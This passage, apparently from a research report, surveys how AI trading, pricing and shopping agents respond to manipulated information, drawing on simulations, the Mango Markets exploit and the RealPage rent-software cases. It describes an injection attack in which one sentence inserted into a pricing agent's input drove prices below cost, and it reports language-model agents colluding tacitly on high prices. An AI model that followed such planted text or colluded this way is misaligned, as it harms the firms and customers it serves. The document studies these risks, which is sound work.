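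Language-model agents might well supply the necessary positive-feedback trading. Wang and Saxena told their agents to follow the trend. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded an asset worth 14 in a simulated market, and the price sometimes rose above 14. Another language model classified the traders' written reasoning. During bubbles, this reasoning relied more on recent price movements than on news about value, and many traders wrote that the asset was overpriced but that they expected to sell before the price fell. Nobody was manipulating these markets, so the experiment shows only that such traders can follow a rising price, not that planning programs could exploit them.

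Goldstein argues that simulations with algorithms predict real behaviour more reliably than laboratory experiments with people, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a simulation. That is a good reason to take the programs' behaviour seriously, but it doesn't make the rest of the simulated market realistic. Real positive-feedback traders can run out of money or change their rules after repeated losses. New speculators can enter, and a rival that recognises the pattern can sell first. Real programs also face market conditions that change while they are still learning.

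Evidence from real markets is scarce. While Gary Gensler still chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, HKUST Business School Magazine reported that there was no evidence that AI collusion had harmed financial markets. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Goldstein points out, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

### A real price that misled a lender

In October 2022, Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by software, showed how much a manipulated price could be worth when a program acted on it automatically. The exchange let customers borrow against the value of their accounts, including profits on trades they hadn't closed. It calculated those profits using a feed that combined prices from several other exchanges.

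Avraham Eisenberg controlled both accounts in a bet on about 480 million MNGO, Mango's own token, at just under four cents each. If the price rose, one account would gain what the other lost. Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the price feed, where little of it normally traded, and the reported price rose more than tenfold in under an hour.

Every ten-cent rise added about $48 million to the winning account's paper profit. Mango's software counted that profit as security and let Eisenberg withdraw about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies, which other customers had deposited. When the price of MNGO fell back, the security was worth far less than the debt, and the losing account couldn't cover what it owed.

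The software followed its rules throughout. The feed reported prices at which people had really traded, so a check for forged data would have found nothing wrong, and the exchange lent the amount those prices allowed. The weakness was that Mango used the price in a small market to decide how much someone could safely borrow. Unlike the doctored comparison site in the valve example, the feed distorted the decisions of only one lending program, so the case doesn't show many separate agents making the same decision.

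Eisenberg returned about $67 million after Mango's token holders voted to accept a settlement. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so he did not decide whether the trades were illegal manipulation. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango, whose software lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral.

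## How pricing agents respond to doctored market information

Mango's lending program read prices and acted on them. A pricing agent also reads prices, but it acts by setting a price of its own, which competing agents then read. Doctoring one agent's information can therefore change its competitors' prices too. It is hard to tell how much the manipulator has moved prices, because pricing agents often arrive at high prices on their own.

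### High prices without an outsider

Most of the experiments use a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues made standard in 2020. In the two-firm version, the firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 each to make, and both set a price at the same time in every round. Each customer buys one of the products or neither. The share of customers who buy from firm i is

q_i = exp[(2 − p_i)/0.25] / (1 + Σ_j exp[(2 − p_j)/0.25])

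where p_i is the firm's price and the sum covers all firms. If each firm maximises its own current profit, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 per potential customer. If they maximise their joint profit, both charge 1.92 and earn 0.337. An index places the actual result on this scale:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the maximum joint profit. It is about −1.95 when they earn nothing, and lower when they sell at a loss. A negative index can result from low prices or from prices so high that few customers buy.

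The threat of punishment can keep prices high here, as it did among Dou and colleagues' trading programs. A firm charging 1.92 could undercut at 1.66 and earn 0.412 for one round, about 0.07 more than before, but it would lose more than that in a single round of competitive pricing afterwards. Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices high this way without communicating.

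Those programs need long training, which made some economists doubt that firms would use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced them with agents running on GPT-4, which needed no such training. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit. The agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with its notes from the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program.

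Prices rose above the competitive level in two versions of the experiment. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the firms earned close to the joint maximum. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually means selling more, the average price was still 1.69. Fish and colleagues, who updated their study in August 2026, report the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

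Another test examined whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. Replacing an agent's plan with one sentence about avoiding a price war raised its next price by about 0.04 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. However, an outsider usually can't reach an agent's own notes, and the test also erased what the agent had written about earlier rounds.

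### How easily high prices break down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' patience, information, type and number. Their main agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to value future profit almost as much as current profit, while short-sighted ones considered only the current round.

| Agents in the market | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
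|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

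Keppo and colleagues give smaller differences for the last three rows (36%, 11% and 3%) because they compare every market with the competitive price for two firms, even though that price falls as more firms enter. When each market is compared with the competitive price for its own number of firms, four sellers overcharged about as much as two, so the evidence that extra sellers reduce overcharging is weaker than it looks. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, and their figure is the average of the lowest final prices.

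The effect of information is easier to explain. Let D be a firm's profit in the round when it undercuts, C its profit when both firms keep prices high, and N its competitive profit. If the other firm notices an undercut with probability ρ and then competes for good, keeping the price high pays only if

δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)]

where δ is the weight the firm puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. With the profits above, δ must be at least 0.39 if the other firm always notices and 0.72 if it notices a quarter of the time. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its competitor's prices stayed at 1.60, and the better-informed agent settled at 1.55 and took some of its customers.

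Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that hiding competitors' prices, or replacing the detailed history with a summary, roughly halved an index of how far prices rose towards the joint-profit maximum. The index fell to 0.13 when agents saw neither competitors' prices nor the detailed history, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 50 rounds instead of choosing one price every round.

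Agents from different vendors differ in many ways at once. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put the cheapest models from four vendors into a four-firm market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.05. Each combination ran 20 times.

| Models running the four firms | Index Δ | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
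| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A negative index needs careful interpretation because prices that are too high can produce one. In the GPT-5 nano market, firms charged so much that they earned less than the competitive profit, and their customers were worse off than under a cartel.

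Mixing models didn't reliably lower the index. It averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that chance could explain. Lee also cites *Institutional AI* (2026), which found that pairs of firms using models from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

The opening prices seem to matter more. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before both models nearly stopped changing them. As a result, markets with two Gemini firms tended to settle at a higher level than the others. The differences between particular mixtures of models are tentative, though, because most aren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

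### What this means for someone trying to steer prices

These results suggest that high prices are easier to disrupt than to establish. Prices stay high only when agents are patient, can see each other's prices and stop undercutting at about the same level. A manipulator may need to disrupt only one of these conditions to lower prices, but has to meet all three to raise them, often without knowing which models the firms use or what their instructions contain.

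A data supplier is better placed than most outsiders to steer pricing agents, because it can affect ρ. It can make undercutting easier to detect without falsifying anything, by giving every seller its competitors' prices quickly and accurately. A similar concern is behind the American case against RealPage, a rent-setting software company.

The timing of a false report could also matter. In Lee's markets, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini changed its price in only 8% of rounds and Claude in only 3%, and each responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price about one time in five. A false report that affected the opening rounds might therefore have a lasting effect, while the same report later might do little. Nobody has tested this, and GPT-5 nano would probably behave differently because its prices kept drifting.

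A manipulator could also enter the market and set prices that other agents copy. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language-model agent faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The agent kept matching the program's price, so both kept selling, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed.

A firm that leads prices up, however, may mostly enrich its competitors. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That small gap gave the DeepSeek firms an index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59.

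### One sentence in one agent's input

*Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tests what happens when a competing firm edits the market information that one pricing agent reads. The firm can't see or change the agent's instructions, and it adds no commands of its own. It might gain access to the information through a company that formats price data or supplies market commentary.

The test used the market described above, with two or three firms. Each agent knew the demand formula and its costs, and saw the last five rounds of prices and its own profits. Every test ran for 300 rounds and normally five times, and the index covers the last 50 rounds. Lee and Park tried three kinds of change:

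- Formatting: a competitor's price might appear in cents, in words or with a different number of decimal places.
- Order: the firms' prices appeared in a different sequence.
- Commentary: a sentence described demand, costs or competition in general terms, without figures or instructions.

The true market stayed the same throughout. Most of the formatting changes also left the agent's information intact, but rounding removed a digit and some versions added a market average.

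Nine of the twelve models were open-weight, from the Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 families. The other three were commercial, and Lee and Park tested those only in two-firm markets.

| Change to one agent's input | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.59 | +0.61 | +0.72 |
| Sentence saying demand is weakening | −1.95 | −1.88 | −0.41 |
| Sentence saying demand is steady | −1.89 | +0.22 | +0.67 |
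| Sentence saying competitors are cutting prices | −1.98 | −1.90 | −0.89 (one run) |
| Competitor's price in words | −0.24 | +0.68 | +0.58 |
| Prices sorted from low to high | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.42 |

The sentence about weakening demand, which contained no figures, cut the average profit in the GPT-4o market by 97%, from 0.293 to 0.008. In the Haiku market, profit fell by 42%, from 0.305 to 0.176. Haiku was the most resistant of the three, but its profit still fell from well above the competitive level to well below it.

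An index near −1.9 could in principle come from absurdly high prices, as Lee's experiment shows, but that is an unlikely response to news of weak demand, and some of the open-weight results rule it out. In the Gemma-9B market, the index fell from −0.15 to −3.84, which is only possible if firms sell below cost. It corresponds to both firms charging about 0.57 for a product that costs 1.00 to make. Llama-8B ended at −3.95 and Mistral-7B at −3.78.

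Larger models weren't consistently safer. Llama-70B's index fell by 1.88. The Qwen models' indexes fell by 0.72, 1.39, 0.45 and 0.35, from the smallest model to the largest. But the two largest were already at −1.45 and −1.60 without interference, so they had little profit left to lose. Gemma-27B's index changed by only 0.04, but it started at −1.85, so the small change is poor evidence of resistance.

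### Did the meaning of the sentence matter?

Any extra text might change a language model's behavior, so Lee and Park also inserted neutral sentences, such as a statement that firms set prices over several rounds. They tried three of these on each of three small models, and none of the nine comparisons showed a clear effect. The sentence about weakening demand lowered the index in all three models, by 1.12 for Qwen-7B, 3.14 for Llama-8B and 4.31 for Gemma-9B relative to the neutral sentences. The content of the sentence therefore seems to explain most of the fall.

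A second control replaced the agents with a program that calculates the most profitable price from the demand formula. The program doesn't read text, so its index stayed at exactly 0 whatever the commentary. It is a benchmark for an agent that uses only the market's true parameters, but it doesn't show how a language model should weigh a report.

Llama-8B's baseline also differed between the two sets of runs. Without interference, it scored −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in the control runs, a gap of almost 2 points, which is larger than many of the effects in the study. The collapse after the gloomy sentence appears in both sets of runs, but smaller changes for this model are unreliable.

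Whether the agents were compliant is debatable. They had the exact demand formula, so a sentence saying that demand was weakening should have added little, though a seller without the formula would have good reason to lower its price. Even if the agents believed the sentence, they overreacted. If each product became worth 0.20 less to every customer, the competitive price would fall from 1.47 to 1.45 and the joint-maximum price from 1.92 to 1.78. Neither change justifies selling at or below cost. For the worst-affected models, pricing that low looks more like a defect in the agent than a sensible decision based on false evidence.

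### Why an untouched competitor follows

Lee and Park edited only one agent's input, but the other firms' prices moved too. In two-firm markets with open-weight models, the sentence about weakening demand moved the other firm's price 83% to 99% as far as the targeted firm's. In three-firm markets, the range was 65% to 99%.

Some of this is what a profit-maximising competitor should do. In this market, a firm's most profitable price, given the other's, satisfies

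p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q)

where q is its own share of customers. A firm with many customers has more to lose from a price cut, because it gives up revenue on sales it would have made anyway. When a competitor takes some of those customers, cutting the price costs less and becomes more attractive.

Suppose both firms charge 1.47 and a false report leads the target to charge 1.27. If the untouched firm stays at 1.47, its share falls from 47% to 30% and its profit from 0.223 to 0.140. Its best response is to cut its price to 1.39, which raises its profit to 0.144. The untouched firm has read nothing false, and it has good reason to cut its price because the target really is cheaper.

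The target then sees the competitor's lower price and has a reason to cut again. Near the competitive price, each firm's best response moves by about 42% of the other's price change. A report that would lower the target's price by 10 cents if the competitor kept its price fixed lowers the target's price by about 12 cents and the competitor's by about 5 once both have adjusted.

The measured spillovers were about twice as large as this calculation predicts. The formula also implies that a firm maximising its current profit would never charge less than 1.25, however low its competitor's price. Its best response would be 1.32 if the target charged 1.00, and 1.27 if the target charged 0.57. Yet in the Gemma-9B market, the untouched firm's price fell 96% as far as the target's, so it too was selling below cost. The untouched agents seem to have matched their competitor's price without working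 out whether doing so was profitable. In Lee's experiment, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek also usually matched a late undercut.

This means a manipulator has to reach fewer agents. The untouched agents never saw the false commentary. The effect reached them through the target's price, which was genuine, so checking the source of their own market reports wouldn't have protected them. Real markets may dampen the effect if some sellers calculate their prices or refuse to sell below cost. But a commentary service might send the same sentence to every seller at once, which Lee and Park didn't test.

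### Who gains and who loses

The strongest effects lowered prices, so customers would benefit at first. Lee and Park show that consumers in this market are better off whenever some prices fall and none rise. The firms lose, including the one that planted the sentence. If its own pricing agent lowers its price to follow the target, that firm loses most of its profit too.

A competitor would therefore need another way to gain. It might have enough money to outlast the target and raise prices after the target leaves the market. Customers could then lose what they gained from the low prices. The simulations don't let firms leave, so they can't show whether this would work. A large buyer has a simpler motive, because it benefits from the low prices immediately.

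There is much less evidence that doctored information can raise prices. In two-firm markets, formatting changes raised Llama-8B's average index from −1.19 to +0.09, but that is only about the competitive profit, and this model's baseline was unstable. In three-firm markets, changing the order of the prices raised the same model's index from −0.60 to +0.54. For GPT-4o, writing the competitor's price in words raised the index by 0.07, far less than the variation between runs.

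Commentary that seemed to favour higher prices barely changed Qwen-7B's index. A sentence about a shift towards premium pricing moved it from −1.75 to −1.71, and one about rising costs moved it to −1.70. The sentence about steady demand helped Qwen-7B in the control experiment but drove GPT-4o-mini's profit almost to zero. A manipulator who wanted higher prices would have to know which model the agents used and test the wording on that model first.

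Lee and Park say that their simulations don't establish that competitors are doing this in real markets. According to Fish and colleagues, firms including Delta and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing. A deployed system might have price limits or require human approval, and its market data may come from a supplier that competitors can't influence. None of the twelve models is among the strongest available in December 2026. Even the most resistant of the commercial ones lost two-fifths of its market's profit.

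## Common pricing software as a real case of steering by a third party

American prosecutors allege that RealPage, a rent-setting software company, used competing landlords' private data to recommend higher rents than a competitive market would have produced. The case is the closest real parallel to an outsider steering many obedient agents. Competing landlords each followed the same company's advice in their own interest, and renters allegedly paid more as a result.

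### How the rent software worked

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports that landlords who licensed RealPage's products gave the company private lease records, including the rent after discounts, the lease terms and status, and the apartment's layout and amenities. Such records reveal more than advertisements do. A landlord who advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month but gives away the first month of a one-year lease charges an average of $1,833 a month, and a competitor who reads only the advertisement may not know that.

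The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) describes how the newer product, AI Revenue Management, turned records into prices. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted how likely an existing tenant was to renew. A chart set a minimum and maximum market rent using other buildings' prices. The software then recommended a price each day for every floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building).

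The software also had limits, which RealPage called guardrails. One raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. Another capped how far the recommendation could move in a day. The Justice Department objected to features that restrained cuts more than increases. Suppose the cap were 4% upwards and 2% downwards. A maximum increase one day and a maximum cut the next would leave the rent 1.9% higher, and ten such pairs would leave it 21% higher, even if demand ended where it began.

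Prosecutors allege that RealPage pushed landlords to accept its recommendations. An "auto-accept" setting put a recommendation into effect without anyone reviewing it. Staff who wanted to reject one had to give a reason, and a RealPage adviser could take the disagreement to their manager. According to ProPublica, one landlord told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Without a comparison with similar buildings, we can't tell how much of the increase the software caused.

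RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. RealPage and the landlords also argue that merely licensing the same software is not a conspiracy, and that landlords remain free to reject its advice. The argument about vacancies has some merit, because software that detects weak demand early should cut rents sooner than a manager who hopes the market will recover.

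According to the complaint, RealPage had 80% of the market for commercial rent-setting software. The share of apartments priced with RealPage is much lower, because many landlords use no such software, and it varies by place. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

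### What happened to rents

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), collected the dates when American property managers adopted pricing software and matched them with apartment data from 2005 to 2019. Compared with other buildings in the same market, those with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps. This supports RealPage's claim that the software responds to demand. But rents were also higher where more buildings used such software, even in buildings that didn't use it.

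Calder-Wang and Kim then compared two models of the rents, one in which each company maximised its own profit and one in which companies using the same software maximised their combined profit. The second model explained the rents better, with an average extra markup of about $25 a month on some 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (December 2024). It found that coordination through pricing software cost affected renters an estimated average of $70 a month in 2023, and $181 in Atlanta. The estimated national total of $3.8 billion implies about 4.5 million apartments, so the gap between the two estimates comes almost entirely from the cost per apartment, not the number of apartments.

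Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination, but their test depends on a correct model of renters' choices, and managers may have adopted the software where they already expected rents to rise. They also couldn't see which recommendations landlords accepted. The Council built on their approach to calculate what coordination would cost, so its $70 figure is not separate evidence that coordination happened. Neither study separates the effect of RealPage's pooling of private data from the effect any good pricing program would have had.

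### The German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) separated better pricing from weaker competition more clearly by comparing German petrol stations that had no nearby competitor with those that had at least one. If the software only helped stations find more profitable prices, isolated stations should have gained too.

Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought pricing software. They looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to competitors. They treated a station as an adopter if several of these shifted at about the same time. Stations that were doing well might have been more likely to buy software, so the researchers also used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict its own adoption.

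Isolated stations' margins didn't rise. In markets with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one appeared to adopt the software, but average margins rose by about 28% if both did, according to a 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both adopted, which suggests the programs, or the people adjusting them, gradually learned not to undercut each other.

This is good evidence that software can weaken competition, but not much evidence about the role vendors play. Assad and colleagues couldn't tell whether two neighbouring stations used the same company's product. Two independent programs might have learned to keep prices high, as pricing agents do in simulations. German stations also have to report their prices to a public database, so a program could track a competitor's prices without a vendor pooling confidential data.

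### Why a vendor might harm customers without a conspiracy

Joseph Harrington's *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) studies a vendor that wants only to sell its pricing software. The firms make no agreement with each other, and each buys the software only if it expects to profit. Harrington shows that the vendor will still design the software differently than a firm would for itself, and that the firms' customers are worse off as a result.

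A small example shows why. Two landlords compete, and demand is weak in half of all months and strong in the rest. Landlord i rents out

q_i = a − 2p_i + p_j

apartments, where p_i is its own price, p_j is its competitor's, and a is 60 in weak months and 120 in strong ones. Costs are zero. A landlord without software can't tell the months apart, so it charges the same price in both. The table shows what happens when both landlords use the same design, and what one would pay for that design if the other already had it. Renters' surplus is the value they get from the apartments beyond the rent.

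| Design | Price in weak and strong months | Average price | Profit per landlord | Most a landlord would pay | Renters' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 30, 30 | 30 | 1,800 | – | 4,500 |
| What each landlord would build for itself | 20, 40 | 30 | 2,000 | 200 | 4,000 |
| What the vendor would build | 15, 45 | 30 | 2,025 | 225 | 3,825 |
| What a cartel would build | 30, 60 | 45 | 2,250 | Nothing | 2,250 |

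The vendor earns more from a design that reacts more sharply to demand. When one landlord raises its price in a strong month, some renters move to the other landlord, which gains more from them because its price is also high. A landlord designing its own software would ignore this benefit to its competitor, but the vendor takes it into account because it sells to both.

Renters lose because prices are highest in the months when they rent most. The average price is 30 in each of the first three rows, so an investigator who checked only whether the software had raised the average would miss the harm.

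The same vendor has no reason to sell the cartel's design to landlords who decide independently. A landlord that used it would earn 2,250, but one that refused it and charged 33.75 every month would earn 2,278, because its competitor would still be charging the higher prices. The alleged pressure on RealPage's users is important because the vendor can sell that design only if something, such as an agreement or pressure to accept recommendations, stops landlords from undercutting each other.

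Harrington has since used this reasoning to propose a test for an unlawful agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim's findings give mixed results on this test. A vendor would make prices swing more with demand even without a conspiracy, while a higher average markup suggests coordination. But the theory assumes that landlords know what they would earn without the software. If they overestimate its benefits or find it expensive to leave, a vendor could raise the average markup even if the landlords had not agreed to anything.

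### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors can legally watch each other and charge the same high price, as long as each decides alone. Harrington's vendor may therefore harm renters without anyone breaking this law.

Plaintiffs have tried to close the gap by alleging a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub and its separate contracts with competing landlords are the spokes. Courts usually also require a rim, which is an understanding among the landlords themselves. Landlords can form one without meeting, but it isn't enough that each happened to choose the same supplier.

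In a July 2026 filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department argued that landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their pricing when they shared private data and adopted software trained on it, understanding that this would probably bring their pricing into line. On this theory, prosecutors need to prove the landlords' agreements with RealPage and the effect of those agreements, but not an agreement among the landlords themselves.

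Judges have disagreed about how much plaintiffs must prove. In December 2024 a judge in Washington state allowed a case against Yardi, another rent-software company, to proceed on the theory that the conduct was illegal in itself, so the plaintiffs would not have to prove that it harmed competition. Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024) notes that two other rulings in similar cases had gone the other way. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed the same pricing software. The hotels kept control of their prices, and the software didn't pool their confidential data.

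Control over prices also mattered in New Jersey. Koenig (2026) reports in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that a federal judge let most of the state's claims proceed because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. A court might take much the same view of a landlord that authorizes an AI agent to follow a vendor's recommendations.

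### What RealPage may still do

A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026. When the two sides announced the deal, Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department's proposed terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four, and they allow a court-appointed monitor to inspect the code.

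The main restriction is that, with narrow exceptions, the software can no longer use private data from competing owners' buildings when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. It can use competitors' private rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. No model may identify local effects in areas smaller than a state.

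These limits make it harder to notice a competitor's private discount quickly. In the pricing simulations, agents kept prices high more easily when they could see each other undercut. But RealPage may still use public data, including advertised rents and discounts, so it can still track much of the competition. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," the antitrust lawyer Lee Hepner told Common Dreams. The German results lend this objection some support, since stations there could follow each other's public prices.

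Other terms deal with the pressure on users and the tilt towards higher rents. Landlords must set their own limits before they can use auto-accept, and the daily cap must allow cuts as large as increases. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them. The software also can't lower the number of apartments a landlord aims to fill, because a building can earn more by charging higher rents and leaving more apartments empty. For example, 94 apartments at $2,100 bring in $197,400 a month, while 97 at $2,000 bring in $194,000.

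Under one little-noticed term, the software may use an artificial demand curve when a building has too little history of its own, but RealPage can't use the same curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. This prevents rents across a city from depending on a single assumption, even one that contains no private data.

The settlement didn't end the other cases. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage argued the settlement left nothing for the states to win. The court refused to dismiss the states' case around the end of September 2026, and nine states are continuing it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026).

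In October another federal court approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The claims cover about seven years, but the total is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters had overpaid in 2023 alone. The settling companies denied wrongdoing, and the settlements do not determine whether they broke the law.

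### State laws on shared algorithms

States have also begun to regulate the software directly. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Companies may not use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy, or coerce anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to include facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent pricing decisions.

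New York's law covers only housing but goes further. It targets software that collects rents or lease information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or occupancy levels. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such advice can be liable even if they never dealt with another landlord. RealPage sued in November 2025, the month before the law was due to take effect, arguing that the state was restricting lawful advice based partly on public information.

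If Harrington's vendor only offers advice and landlords adopt it independently, California's ban on coercion doesn't apply, and a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy. New York's rule could apply if the software drew on several landlords' data. The drawback of not requiring proof of harm is that the rule could also cover software that mainly helps landlords fill empty apartments.

### How close this comes to manipulation

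RealPage had most of what a manipulator needs. Landlords gave it access to their decisions, it could see how they responded to its advice, and their rents affected one another. It also gained from their success, but through licence fees rather than rents.

But landlords chose to pay for RealPage's advice and could stop using it, so RealPage was not an intruder. The lease records it supplied were largely true, so they would have passed a provenance check. The landlords also stood to gain from higher rents, whereas the buyers in the valve example paid more and received their orders late. Finally, the software advised companies run by people, so the case can't show how AI agents would react to similar recommendations.

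How long the steering can last depends partly on who gains from it. If a vendor's advice cost its customers money, they would have a reason to compare their results with and without the software. In the two-landlord example, that comparison would persuade a landlord to keep paying, because the loss falls on renters, who have no contract with the vendor and can't switch the software off.

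## Purchasing agents and competition for limited resources

Landlords chose RealPage as their adviser and could drop it. A purchasing agent has less control over what it reads, because much of it comes from the sellers it is judging or the platform that ranks them.

### From search to order

A purchasing agent typically searches for products, narrows the results to a shortlist, compares the options on it and places an order. An outsider may be able to influence each of these steps.

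| Step | What the agent does | What an outsider may be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query and reads some of the results | The ranking, and the number of competing listings |
| Shortlist | Drops products that miss the requirements | Descriptions, stated stock and delivery dates |
| Comparison | Weighs price, quality and reputation | Reviews, ratings, badges and endorsements |
| Order | Accepts an offer and pays | Which offer arrives first |

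Small advantages at several steps multiply. Suppose an agent finds a product 50% of the time, shortlists it in half of those cases, and buys it 80% of the time it is shortlisted. The chance of a sale is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If the seller makes each of those figures 8% larger, the chance rises to about 25%.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared shopping agents built on five language models, across 7,000 shopping sessions, with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low rank did less to deter them from inspecting a listing. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the ranking.

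### Position, badges and descriptions

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a mock web page with eight products in two rows. They shuffled the positions, added badges at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, which let them estimate the effect of each change on the agents' choices separately.

A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents bought it. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the top left. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and it persisted when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

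The table shows how other changes affected a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| A rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| A "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Labeling a product as an advertisement slightly reduced its sales, but Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller that gained the platform's endorsement badge could charge 65% to 138% more, depending on the AI model, without losing customers. A platform that sold the badge, or an outsider who could manipulate the formula for awarding it, would strongly influence what these agents buy.

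Ratings are easiest to change when a product has few reviews. To raise its average from 4.4 to 4.5 stars, a product with 100 reviews needs 20 more five-star reviews, while one with 40,000 reviews needs 8,000 more.

An agent can reasonably give weight to a badge or a rating, since both are usually related to quality. Responding to position is harder to defend, because position was random here. In a real shop, though, a high rank often reflects sales or relevance, so the same habit might work fairly well for a buyer until somebody manipulates the ranking.

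Sellers can also gain by rewriting a description without lying. In another experiment, a second AI model, instructed not to invent features, saw the page and every product's market share, then rewrote one seller's description to appeal to the buying agent. The seller's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model, the new description made no clear difference. In the rest, the gain could be large, such as 15.4 points for a brand of toilet paper with Claude and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini.

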